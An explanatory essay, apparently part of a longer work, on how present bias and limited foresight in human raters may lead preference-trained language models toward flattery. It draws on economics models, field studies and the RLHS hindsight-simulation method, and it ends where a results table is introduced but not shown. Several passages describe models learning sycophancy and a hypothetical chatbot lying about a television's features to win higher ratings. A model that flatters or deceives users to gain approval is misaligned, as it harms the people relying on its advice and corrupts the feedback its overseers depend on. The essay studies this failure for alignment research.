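# Present bias in human raters and its effect on language models trained on their preferences

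## Present bias, raters and training on preferences

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what one feels now, so that people choose differently on the spot than they would in advance. Economists use the idea to explain why people put off saving, dieting and unpleasant work. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers, which people mostly give within moments of reading. These judgements may favour flattery, reassurance and quick answers over what the same people would endorse later, and training may then build that preference into the model.

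Suppose a user shows a chatbot her plan for a small catering business. The plan leaves out the cost of staff, and at the prices she lists she would lose money on every event. The chatbot offers two replies and asks which she prefers. One praises the idea and urges her to start, and the other points out the missing costs. The praise is pleasant to read but does nothing for her afterwards, while the frank reply stings a little but may save her a year of losses. Economists measure how good something is for a person in units of utility. If the praise gives her 5 units now and 0 later, and the frank reply gives her 1 now and 6 later, the frank reply is worth more in total, 7 against 5. Whether she chooses it depends on how much weight she gives to the later benefit.

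### The formula

The usual model of present bias adds a single parameter to ordinary discounting. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a 1997 paper on household saving, took it from earlier work on altruism between generations. Leaving out uncertainty, it reads:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t} \delta^{\tau} u_{t+\tau}$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility a person feels now, and the sum covers the utility she will feel in later periods. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which compounds with each period of delay. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight on all later utility by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. The weights on successive periods are therefore 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, which drop sharply between now and the next period and gradually after that. Laibson called this "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates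 the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people.

When β equals 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential discounting and preferences are consistent, meaning that how a person ranks an earlier pleasure against a later one does not depend on when she is asked. When β is below 1, her ranking can change with the date. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1 most people are apt to put the work off.

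The catering plan works the same way. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that there is no other discounting. When she chooses on the spot, flattery is worth 5 and frankness is worth 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, so she picks flattery. Now suppose the chatbot had asked her a week earlier which kind of reply she would want. Both replies would then be in the future, so β would discount all of their value. Flattery would be worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and frankness 0.5 × (1 + 6) = 3.5, so she would ask for frankness. A week later she would still pick flattery, though she had learned nothing new about the plan or the replies.

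Plain impatience does not produce this. Suppose another user has no present bias (β = 1) but halves the value of everything with each week of delay. If "later" means one week after reading, she too prefers flattery on the spot, 5 to 4. Asked a week ahead, she still prefers it, 2.5 to 2. She may be unwise, but her preference is the same at both times, so a developer who trains on her click is giving her what she would have chosen in advance.

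With the payoffs in the example, the reversal occurs only if 5 exceeds 1 + 6β, so β must be below 2/3. Most measurements find a weaker bias than that. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) for non-monetary rewards. At 0.75, the user values the frank reply at 5.5 and the alternative at 5, and so chooses the frank reply even on the spot.

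The threshold moves with the payoffs, though. Flattery leads by 4 in the moment, so if frankness is worth G more later, a reversal happens when G lies between 4 and 4/β. Below that range flattery wins whenever one asks, and above it frankness does. At β = 0.5 the range runs from 4 to 8, at 0.75 from 4 to about 5.3, and at 0.94 it has almost closed. Present bias of ordinary strength thus flips fairly close calls and leaves lopsided ones alone. (How praise from a chatbot compares with the rewards in those 86 studies is anyone's guess.)

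Two features of the present-bias model are easy to miss outside economics. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, stress that it applies to the timing of utility, not the timing of payments, and that it concerns a preference for the present specifically, not for sooner over later in general. The effect of present bias on how a user values a chatbot's reply therefore depends on when she feels the pleasure or discomfort. It doesn't make a quick answer more attractive if she won't need it until next month, unless she enjoys the quickness itself.

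People also differ in how well they foresee their own bias. In the 1999 paper's terms, a naive user believes she will choose the frank reply next time, while a sophisticated one expects to give in. The sophisticated user might therefore write a standing instruction telling the chatbot to criticise everything she shows it. Economists do not agree on how to decide which of her two judgements should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for the long-run view, which means setting β to 1 and here favours frankness by 7 to 5.

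### Who the raters are and when they rate

A rater is anyone whose judgement of a response is recorded. Most of the data for the best-known models comes from professional workforces, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training from human feedback. In an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a paid annotator held a conversation with the model and marked which of two answers was better, on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. In other projects, one person writes the prompt and another compares the answers. Annotators follow detailed written instructions about what to reward.

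Volunteers and customers also rate answers. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, see two answers side by side and vote for one or declare a tie. ChatGPT has at times shown users two drafts and asked them to choose. Many applications put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each response, so users rate each answer on its own. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to compare its models varies by application.

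Nearly all of these are on-the-spot ratings, given during or just after reading. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that people often give such feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or experienced any consequences. Developers have practical reasons to collect ratings quickly. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and developers want ratings of answers from the model they are currently training or a closely related one. Late data tends to be less useful because the model may have changed. A developer who waited three months to ask the same rater again would be collecting opinions about a model it had already replaced.

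A typical preference dataset holds the prompt, the candidate responses, a label for the winner and often a timestamp, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes. It doesn't record what the rater had read before, how long she had been working, whether she had taken a break, or what she thought a month later.

Whether "present bias" is the right name depends largely on the kind of rater. A paid annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's catering plan does not enjoy the praise and will not lose the money. The 5 and the 6 are the stranger's utilities, and the annotator gets none of her own from the replies for the formula to discount. If she marks the flattering reply as better, she may have misjudged what the stranger needs, or she may be following instructions that reward a warm tone.

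The rater can still be present-biased about her own work, since checking the plan's arithmetic takes effort now and any penalty for carelessness comes later. Cheung and colleagues find that present bias is stronger for real effort than for money, but weaker than for consumption. But this bias would make her ratings hasty, and hasty ratings would favour flattery only if flattering answers look best at a glance.

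Present bias in the strict sense therefore applies most directly to users who rate their own conversations. Arena voters and annotators who write their own prompts are an intermediate case, depending on whether the answer affects their own lives. The literature often doesn't make this distinction. For example, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists the myopic reasoning of annotators alongside people's general tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Both may be real, but evidence of the general tendency is not evidence that annotators with no stake in the outcome reason myopically.

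The distinction also weakens the case for having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers. Lambert records an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since that person may favor answers that agree with them. Using a different rater avoids this bias but excludes the only person with a stake in what happens later.

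### From ratings to a trained model

The standard name for training on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that has already learned to follow instructions, usually from written examples. The model produces two or more responses to each of many prompts, and raters compare the responses in pairs, picking the better one each time.

Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). The most common design, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability of winning:

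$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, raters have a 50% chance of choosing either one. A gap of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

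Suppose 73% of users in the caterer's position click on praise. The reward model then learns to score praise one point above frankness for prompts like hers. This gap is a reward tilt, the amount by which a reward model scores agreeing responses above correcting ones on the same prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a standard account in which one fixed preference lies behind the data, so the other 27% of clicks are treated as noise and not as a separate opinion. More data reduces the effect of random errors, but it does not remove a bias that raters share and only makes the estimate of it more precise.

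The label also doesn't record how close the choice was. The caterer's 5 to 4 goes into the dataset the same way a 5 to 0 would. Even Anthropic's early work, which used an eight-point scale, reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

The developers then adjust the language model itself so that its responses score well. They do not let it chase the score without limit, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that wanders far from familiar text can find responses that score highly and are no good. So the training objective subtracts a penalty for straying from the starting model:

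$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\eta} \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible responses. As the optimisation pressure η increases, the model moves further from its starting point and towards responses with high reward scores, so it picks up more of any bias towards praise in those scores.

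Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to apply pressure without changing the language model's parameters. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the top one. With N = 1 there is no selection, and a larger N means more pressure. Developers can do this while answering users, or they can collect the top responses and train on them. Mathematical analysis and several experiments have examined how far either method magnifies a given bias, and the answer depends on more than the raters.

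Human ratings are also only part of this stage. Developers write specifications or "constitutions" that describe how a model should behave, and have other models grade responses against them. For mathematics or precise formatting, a program can check the answer, so no preference ratings are needed. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. AI graders do not feel flattered when a response praises a plan, but people wrote their instructions, and they may have learned what counts as a good answer from earlier human ratings.

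### Four explanations of a rating that someone later regrets

A month after choosing the reply that contained praise, the caterer says that she chose the wrong one. This could be due to present bias, a lack of information, a careless click or a change in what she wants from a chatbot. Each cause requires a different fix, but researchers can't distinguish them using only on-the-spot ratings.

If the cause was present bias, the rater already had some idea that frankness would serve her better and wanted the praise anyway. To detect this, an experimenter has to hold her information fixed and change only the timing. She should choose frankness if she is asked in advance, or if both replies will reach her tomorrow, since neither then offers anything now. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* report this pattern in thirsty people choosing between some juice and twice as much five minutes later.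 When the smaller amount was available immediately, 60% took it, but only 30% did when both options were delayed by twenty minutes. Regret alone should not cure this bias, so she is likely to choose the praise again when she has a new plan next month.

Missing information looks different from present bias in the formula. If she believed the praise, she put the later benefit of frankness at about 0 instead of 6. She would then prefer flattery by 5 to 1 on the spot, and would also prefer it a week ahead. Her judgement changes when she learns about the staff costs, whatever the date. Telling her the facts, or the eventual outcome, before she rates can therefore distinguish the two explanations. An uninformed user will switch to the frank reply, but a user with a β of 0.5 will not, because she has already counted the 6. Some proposals build on this by showing raters a simulated future. Gebreegziabher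 and colleagues provide a little field evidence for the informational account. They asked eight people to re-rate chatbot conversations after later events in their lives, and participants who changed their ratings attributed the change more to things like checking other sources than to the passage of time.

Noise may account for much of the difference between raters' earlier and later judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and answer differently when asked again. Analysts can check for this by repeating the question under the same conditions, perhaps with the order of the replies swapped or the wording changed. If the caterer's choice flips within the hour, the caterer never had much of a preference for a later judgement to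 overturn. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent annotators from existing ratings, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was directionally biased, so noise in this wide sense need not cancel out.

Finally, her taste may have changed. Perhaps she wanted encouragement in March but by April had come to value criticism for its own sake. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats such change as normal and proposes judging a whole course of interaction by the preferences a person holds at the end of it. If her taste has really changed, her on-the-spot choices will change too. She will click on the frank reply while it still stings, which a present-biased user would not do. In that case, her March rating was accurate when she gave it but is now out of date.

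However, information is rarely held fixed in ordinary data. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a consistent drift towards the immediately pleasant option is not enough to establish present bias. The lecture notes treat such a drift as evidence of present bias, on the grounds that changing tastes should scatter in all directions. Strack and Taubinsky's example is a well-known experiment in which about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead and about 20% did when the time came.

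A drift of that kind can occur without present bias. In the chatbot case, suppose that in 80% of weeks the user's plan is a daydream and praise is better for her by 1 unit, and that in the other 20% she is about to invest her savings and frankness is better by 5. A week ahead, she doesn't know which sort of week it will be, so she should ask for frankness, which is better by 0.2 on average. On the day she does know, and four times out of five she rightly picks praise. The drift runs mostly toward praise, even though she has been consistent throughout.

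Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under common assumptions about the shape of preferences, revised choices rule out a time-consistent chooser only if a ranking reverses every time, which hardly ever happens. Estimates of β are also fragile. From one stylised set of choices about when to do a task, they derive values between 0.15 and 8.17, depending on what they assume about the task's costs and what people learn between the two dates.

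The published version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), offers a solution for cases where experimenters can put a price on the options. They would ask the caterer, once in advance and once on the spot, how much money payable in the distant future she would give up to get the frank reply instead of the praise. Distant money is a useful measure because nothing she learns this week should change its value to her. A thumbs-up provides no such measure, even if a second one is collected a month later.

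## The view that raters reward the moment at the expense of later judgement

A developer who trains a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks assumes that people approve of what is good for them. Critics argue that much on-the-spot approval is an impulsive response to whatever is pleasant now, so a system trained on it serves people's impulses against what they want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the clearest version of this argument in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They write about social media and video platforms, but other researchers apply the same reasoning to language models.

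Kleinberg and colleagues start from a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. A host who takes this as proof of enjoyment will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that somebody moves it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The argument depends on the host meaning well, and Kleinberg and colleagues likewise assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy, although people often blame the failings of platforms on advertising revenue. They show that such a platform can still make its users worse off, because it sees what users do and has to guess what they want.

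### A user with two selves

In the model, a user works through a stream of items, such as videos. Her long-run self, "system 2", gets an average value v from each video while she is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she still wants more with probability q, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "span" of the content. Otherwise, further videos are worth nothing to her.

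Her impulsive self, "system 1", reacts only to the video in front of her. With probability p the video appeals to it, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call p "moreishness", the quality that makes people reach for one more chip. System 2 regains control only when a video fails to appeal to system 1. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app. It is sophisticated in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense, so it foresees how long she will keep watching.

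A session therefore has two phases. Until she has had enough, she watches 1/(1−q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that she watches another p/(1−p) on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases gives her engagement (the expected number of videos) and her welfare as system 2 judges it:

$$\text{engagement} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

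If her welfare would be negative, she stays away, and engagement and welfare are both zero. A higher p raises engagement and lowers welfare.

Suppose each video is worth 3 to her while she is interested, her time is worth 1, and q is 0.5. Without system 1, she would watch two videos, for a net gain of 4. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

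| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who watched only the middle column would see sessions triple in length and conclude that each change had made users happier, until all the users left at once. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. They suggest this explains why people who delete their accounts "cold turkey" are often among the heaviest users.

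Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.8 by finding videos that hold her real interest for longer, the log again shows five videos, but her welfare is 10 instead of 1.

Moreishness is not always harmful, since gripping videos may also be better ones. Suppose each video in the same example is worth 3 + p. The viewer's welfare then rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.2, as p goes from 0 to 0.29, so a platform that removed everything gripping would go too far. Above 0.29 her welfare falls, while engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.85 and she is on the verge of quitting.

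Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, the most engaging content either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over five turns would be doing much the same, and we could explain why the user keeps reading without assuming an impulsive self.

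The model draws on the economics of present bias but has no present-bias parameter (β). It covers any case in which people choose in the moment what they do not want on reflection, whether from myopia or inattention. It also treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which defenders of on-the-spot choice dispute. The model therefore shows what would follow from a split between impulse and considered preference, but not how large the split is or whether present bias causes it.

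### What a platform can infer

A platform that has data only on session lengths cannot tell whether a user is enjoying herself or stuck. An independent programmer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the user's feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem.

The platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with p at 0.75, the user wanted two videos and watched five, and the difference of three is enough to work out p. Surveys after each session could help too. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A change that lengthens sessions while fewer people open the app is another warning sign. The platform can also insert a break into the feed, which gives system 2 a chance to act. If many users leave as soon as the break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there.

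All of these methods rely on assumptions about what a survey answer or a break means, and those assumptions cannot come from the behavioural data. A platform can do without these methods if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, because maximising engagement then gives users close to the best result available.

### How much work it takes to steer an algorithm

Users who dislike the items an algorithm offers can also refuse them until it offers others. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user must look to benefit from this. In his model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and her system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm estimates the user's type and offers whatever it predicts will keep her engaged longest.

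One of his examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode. This mode makes conversations longer because emotional validation keeps people talking, even if it delays progress. The patient considers carefully whether to engage with the chatbot in that mode, but how long she then stays depends on impulse. The algorithm picks the default mode for each week of her therapy. To change the default, she has to turn down affirming sessions and lose whatever good they would have done her.

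Let an affirming session be worth $r_a$ to her and a more demanding one $r_b$, which is larger. When the habits of other users strongly favour the affirming mode, she will refuse it only if her planning horizon, counted in sessions, is longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If the affirming session is worth 4 and the better one is worth 5, a user must look more than five sessions ahead. If the affirming session is worth only 1, a horizon of 1.25 sessions is enough. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. A user whose horizon is too short accepts every affirming session, so the algorithm gains nothing by offering her anything else.

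Shirali finds that users don't need to plan as far ahead if they can send a signal that carries a small penalty for them, such as pressing a button that only registers disinterest. If affirming sessions last twice as long as demanding ones and the penalty for pressing the button is 0.5, the horizon a user needs drops from 5 sessions to 3.5.

The therapy case is an illustration with no data behind it. The model also rests on generous assumptions: users know what each option is worth to them, and the algorithm knows how users behave. The patience it measures is the ordinary kind, δ in Laibson's formula, so a user with no present bias could still fail to steer the chatbot.

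### Evidence from the field

An early field test, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), followed customers of an online DVD rental service for four months. It compared "should" films, such as documentaries, with "want" films, such as action films. The same customer typically kept should films significantly longer than want films before returning them. When customers rented the more high-minded of two films first, the probability that they returned the two in reverse order rose by 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%.

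The pattern fits present bias, since people choose a documentary for a future evening but prefer an action film when the evening comes. But the effect on reversals is small. Even if the 1.3% means percentage points, that is about one extra reversal per 77 pairs of films. The difference in holding times also shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that some of them learned to predict what they would want to watch. Strack and Taubinsky's objection applies here too, because customers don't know how tired they will be until the night itself.

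A study of smartphone use avoids much of that objection. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and participants mostly could not override them on the spot. They were not paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them to the end of the twelve weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limit-setting feature.

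Someone who only expects to learn more by this evening has little reason to lock her phone this morning, since the lock would also stop her from scrolling when she had good reason to. Paying for such a lock is therefore better evidence of a conflict between her morning and evening selves than a change of mind is. Some people may set limits because they are confused or want to please the experimenters, but Allcott and colleagues respond that participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who used them more also reported more trouble controlling their phone use.

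The researchers also paid a separate random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so part of the behaviour was habit. Using a model that combines both results, Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems amplified by habit. That figure depends on assumptions about the shape of demand. The participants had also volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect.

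Individuals differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the welfare loss at about $20 billion a year across American users. The benefits they cite for individual platforms are much larger, from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a product and still be much better off having it.

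Unlike the two experiments above, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined what an algorithm does with impulsive behaviour, in this case on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

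The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent political tweets, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower, but across all subjects they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06. Engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted in politics and a passable one elsewhere, which is consistent with a model in which some content appeals to impulse and some has lasting value.

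### From feeds to chatbots

Kleinberg and colleagues end with the broader claim that algorithms built on human behaviour, including systems trained on expert judgement, inherit the biases of the people who supply the data. Shirali makes the connection to language models explicit, noting that the usual training methods, including those built on the Bradley-Terry formula, assume consistent preferences, and that "engagement" in his own model could equally be human approval.

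Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the argument to raters, citing psychological research showing that people make judgements they would reject on deeper reflection. The paper lists myopia among the biases that could affect ratings, but it links flattery to egocentric bias. It suggests that this bias may lead raters to endorse responses that match their own beliefs, which would teach reward models to favour sycophancy. A rater with that bias could still prefer agreement after long reflection.

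It discusses avoiding situations where bias is extreme, or modeling the bias to "invert" it. The caterer from the previous section, for example, values praise at 5 and frankness at 4 on the spot. A developer who knew that she halves all later benefits could undo the halving and get 5 for praise and 7 for frankness. This works only if present bias is why she preferred the praise. If she had simply believed the praise, she would have seen no later benefit in frankness, and there would be nothing to double. The developer would also need her valuations, which a click does not record.

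*Institutional AI* (2026) gives the strongest version of this view for language models. It argues that agreeing with users tends to score well on measures of approval, even when it conflicts with accuracy or users' long-run interests, so training gradually leads the model to pursue agreeableness for its own sake. The paper argues that better instructions will not fix this because the fault lies in the objective. It cites experiments such as those in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), where people and reward models sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to truthful ones. The best-known case from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery.

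### How far a rating resembles a click

A thumbs-up has a lot in common with a click on a video. People usually give both before they see any consequences, and companies treat both as evidence of a single, consistent preference. A reward model fitted to such ratings will give praise the same high score whether it helped people or only pleased them, much as a viewing log looks the same whether a user was happy to watch five videos or couldn't stop.

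The chip analogy may fit language models better than it fits platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who can design each chip to make the guest eat as much as possible. Platforms approximate this by searching an enormous stock of existing content, whereas a language model writes every reply from scratch.

The analogy is weaker on the most important point, because a request for a rating prompts the kind of reflection that system 1 prevents in the platform model. There, system 1 does harm by keeping the user from asking herself whether she wants to go on. Platform researchers use ratings to correct for engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a survey taken straight after a session as a noisy measure of the user's real welfare, and Shirali's disinterest button, which works much like a thumbs-down, is a tool of system 2. Milli and colleagues compared behaviour with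 stated preferences, which they collected by asking people about tweets they had just read. Those are on-the-spot ratings by the definitions used here, so the Twitter audit is evidence that ratings differ from clicks but doesn't show whether they differ from later judgement.

Someone who holds the view can reply that people don't necessarily reflect before answering a question. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to users who pick the next video from a menu. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but the thumbnails can trigger it again. The user scans the options in random order and takes the first that appeals to system 1, her impulsive side. System 2 chooses only if none does. With two options that each have a 30% chance of appealing to system 1, it makes the choice 51% of the time. This description would fit a caterer who sees two drafts side by side and stops reading at the warm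 one, but it fits a paid annotator with several pages of instructions less well.

A deliberate rating can be biased too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets for each user by that user's own ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The study had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might give a different result. By contrast, an earlier Facebook study found that ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism based on race or religion. Milli and colleagues infer that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference and not only an impulse.

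If chatbot ratings work the same way, they would filter out replies that provoke people and keep replies that agree with them. That would produce sycophancy without any present bias. Collecting the ratings a month later would do little to reduce it, because raters would still like being agreed with.

The harm also differs from that in the platform model, where users lose more time with each unwanted video. A rating doesn't measure time spent, and a user who stayed too long can still give the fifth video a thumbs-down. Flattery harms users through what they do next, such as opening a catering business that loses money on every event. Users can also quit a platform that keeps them watching too long, which eventually shows its operators that something is wrong. Annotators are paid to keep comparing answers, so their data contains no such signal.

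An experiment like the screen-time one could test this view directly on chatbots. Experimenters could offer users a setting that makes the chatbot frank for the next month and that can't be switched off mid-conversation. If people paid for the setting, while those without it kept giving praise a thumbs-up, the ratings would be rewarding a momentary desire for praise that users want to restrain.

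## The view that raters fail because they cannot see what follows

If the caterer believed the praise when she pressed thumbs-up, she was predicting that the business would make money. She was wrong, partly because of the reply she was rating. On this view, people who rate advice on the spot are predicting how it will turn out, and training rewards a model for making that prediction more favorable, whether or not the outcome improves.

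*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument. The title stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", a method that shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate. A 2024 workshop abstract of *RLHS* attributed the fault to "shortsighted feedback" and proposed delaying the feedback. The 2025 paper and the version published in a conference volume (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attribute it instead to predictions that the AI can influence. If prediction is the problem, delay helps only when raters learn the outcome in the meantime, so it would not help a customer who leaves a new television in its box for a month before rating it.

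### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide an encounter into two phases. The user talks to the chatbot until time k, and then she acts. They measure the advice by her utility while she acts:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what she does, and $r$ is how good the result is for her, given her preferences. $\gamma$ is the ordinary discount factor, like $\delta$ in Laibson's formula, and there is no present-bias factor.

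Let EU(s, z) be the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Her state of mind affects what she does next, so it belongs in the formula. The two values are then:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Foresight value and hindsight value differ only in whose beliefs about the world go into the average. Foresight value uses the rater's beliefs b, which depend on z and therefore on what the chatbot just told her. Hindsight value uses the beliefs $P_W$ of a "world model", a system that predicts what will happen, and developers can keep those beliefs independent of the chatbot's reply. A chatbot can raise foresight value by helping her act well or by making her think the world is better than it is, but it can raise hindsight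 value only by helping her act well.

A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three sets in a shop has it. A suitable purchase at the best price scores 1, no purchase scores 0 and an unsuitable purchase scores −1. If an honest chatbot tells her that none of the sets is suitable, she buys nothing, and the conversation's foresight value and true value are both 0. If a dishonest chatbot tells her that the cheapest set has 8K and she is 95% sure of it, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the true value is −1. Asked right after the conversation, she would have good reason to prefer the dishonest chatbot, even without present bias.

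### Why the simulation can be imperfect

In the proposed method, a real or simulated user reads the advice and makes a decision. The world model, which can be another language model, then generates a plausible outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K. The rater sees this outcome along with the conversation and gives her rating.

Suppose the world model wrongly simulates the set as having 8K 20% of the time. The dishonest chatbot then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, still worse than the 0 for honesty. A bolder lie would not raise that score, because the 20% does not depend on what the chatbot said. With an ordinary rater, by contrast, an invented test report might raise her confidence from 95% to 99%, and her rating with it. Liang and colleagues can therefore use simulated outcomes from the AI's own world model, even though some of them are wrong.

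Independence gives only limited protection, however. If 60% of the world model's simulations wrongly showed the set as having 8K, buying it would earn 0.2 on average, more than buying nothing. The chatbot would then learn to talk customers into buying it, with false claims if those worked best. So the errors must also be small enough not to make a bad decision look good. The rater also still reads the conversation, and may reward a pleasant tone whatever the outcome.

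The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that showing N steps of the future leaves out a difference in utility of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a maximum possible total of 10. The proof assumes that the rater weighs the outcomes she sees exactly as the utility formula does, so it does not apply to a present-biased rater.

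### Three simulated advice services

Liang and colleagues tested the argument on chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot had the full list, though in some versions the user could see the prices.

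A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. It talked to the chatbots of two competing services, decided what to choose, and picked the service it found more satisfactory. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a separate test set of 1,200 scenarios. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on these comparisons. In one condition, the simulated user picked a service straight after the conversation. In the other, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether the option it had chosen met its requirement.

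The true utility score follows the rule in the television example, with an adjustment for price. The score for a suitable purchase is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K set costs $1,438 and the customer buys one for $1,860, the score is 0.77.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model, and DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

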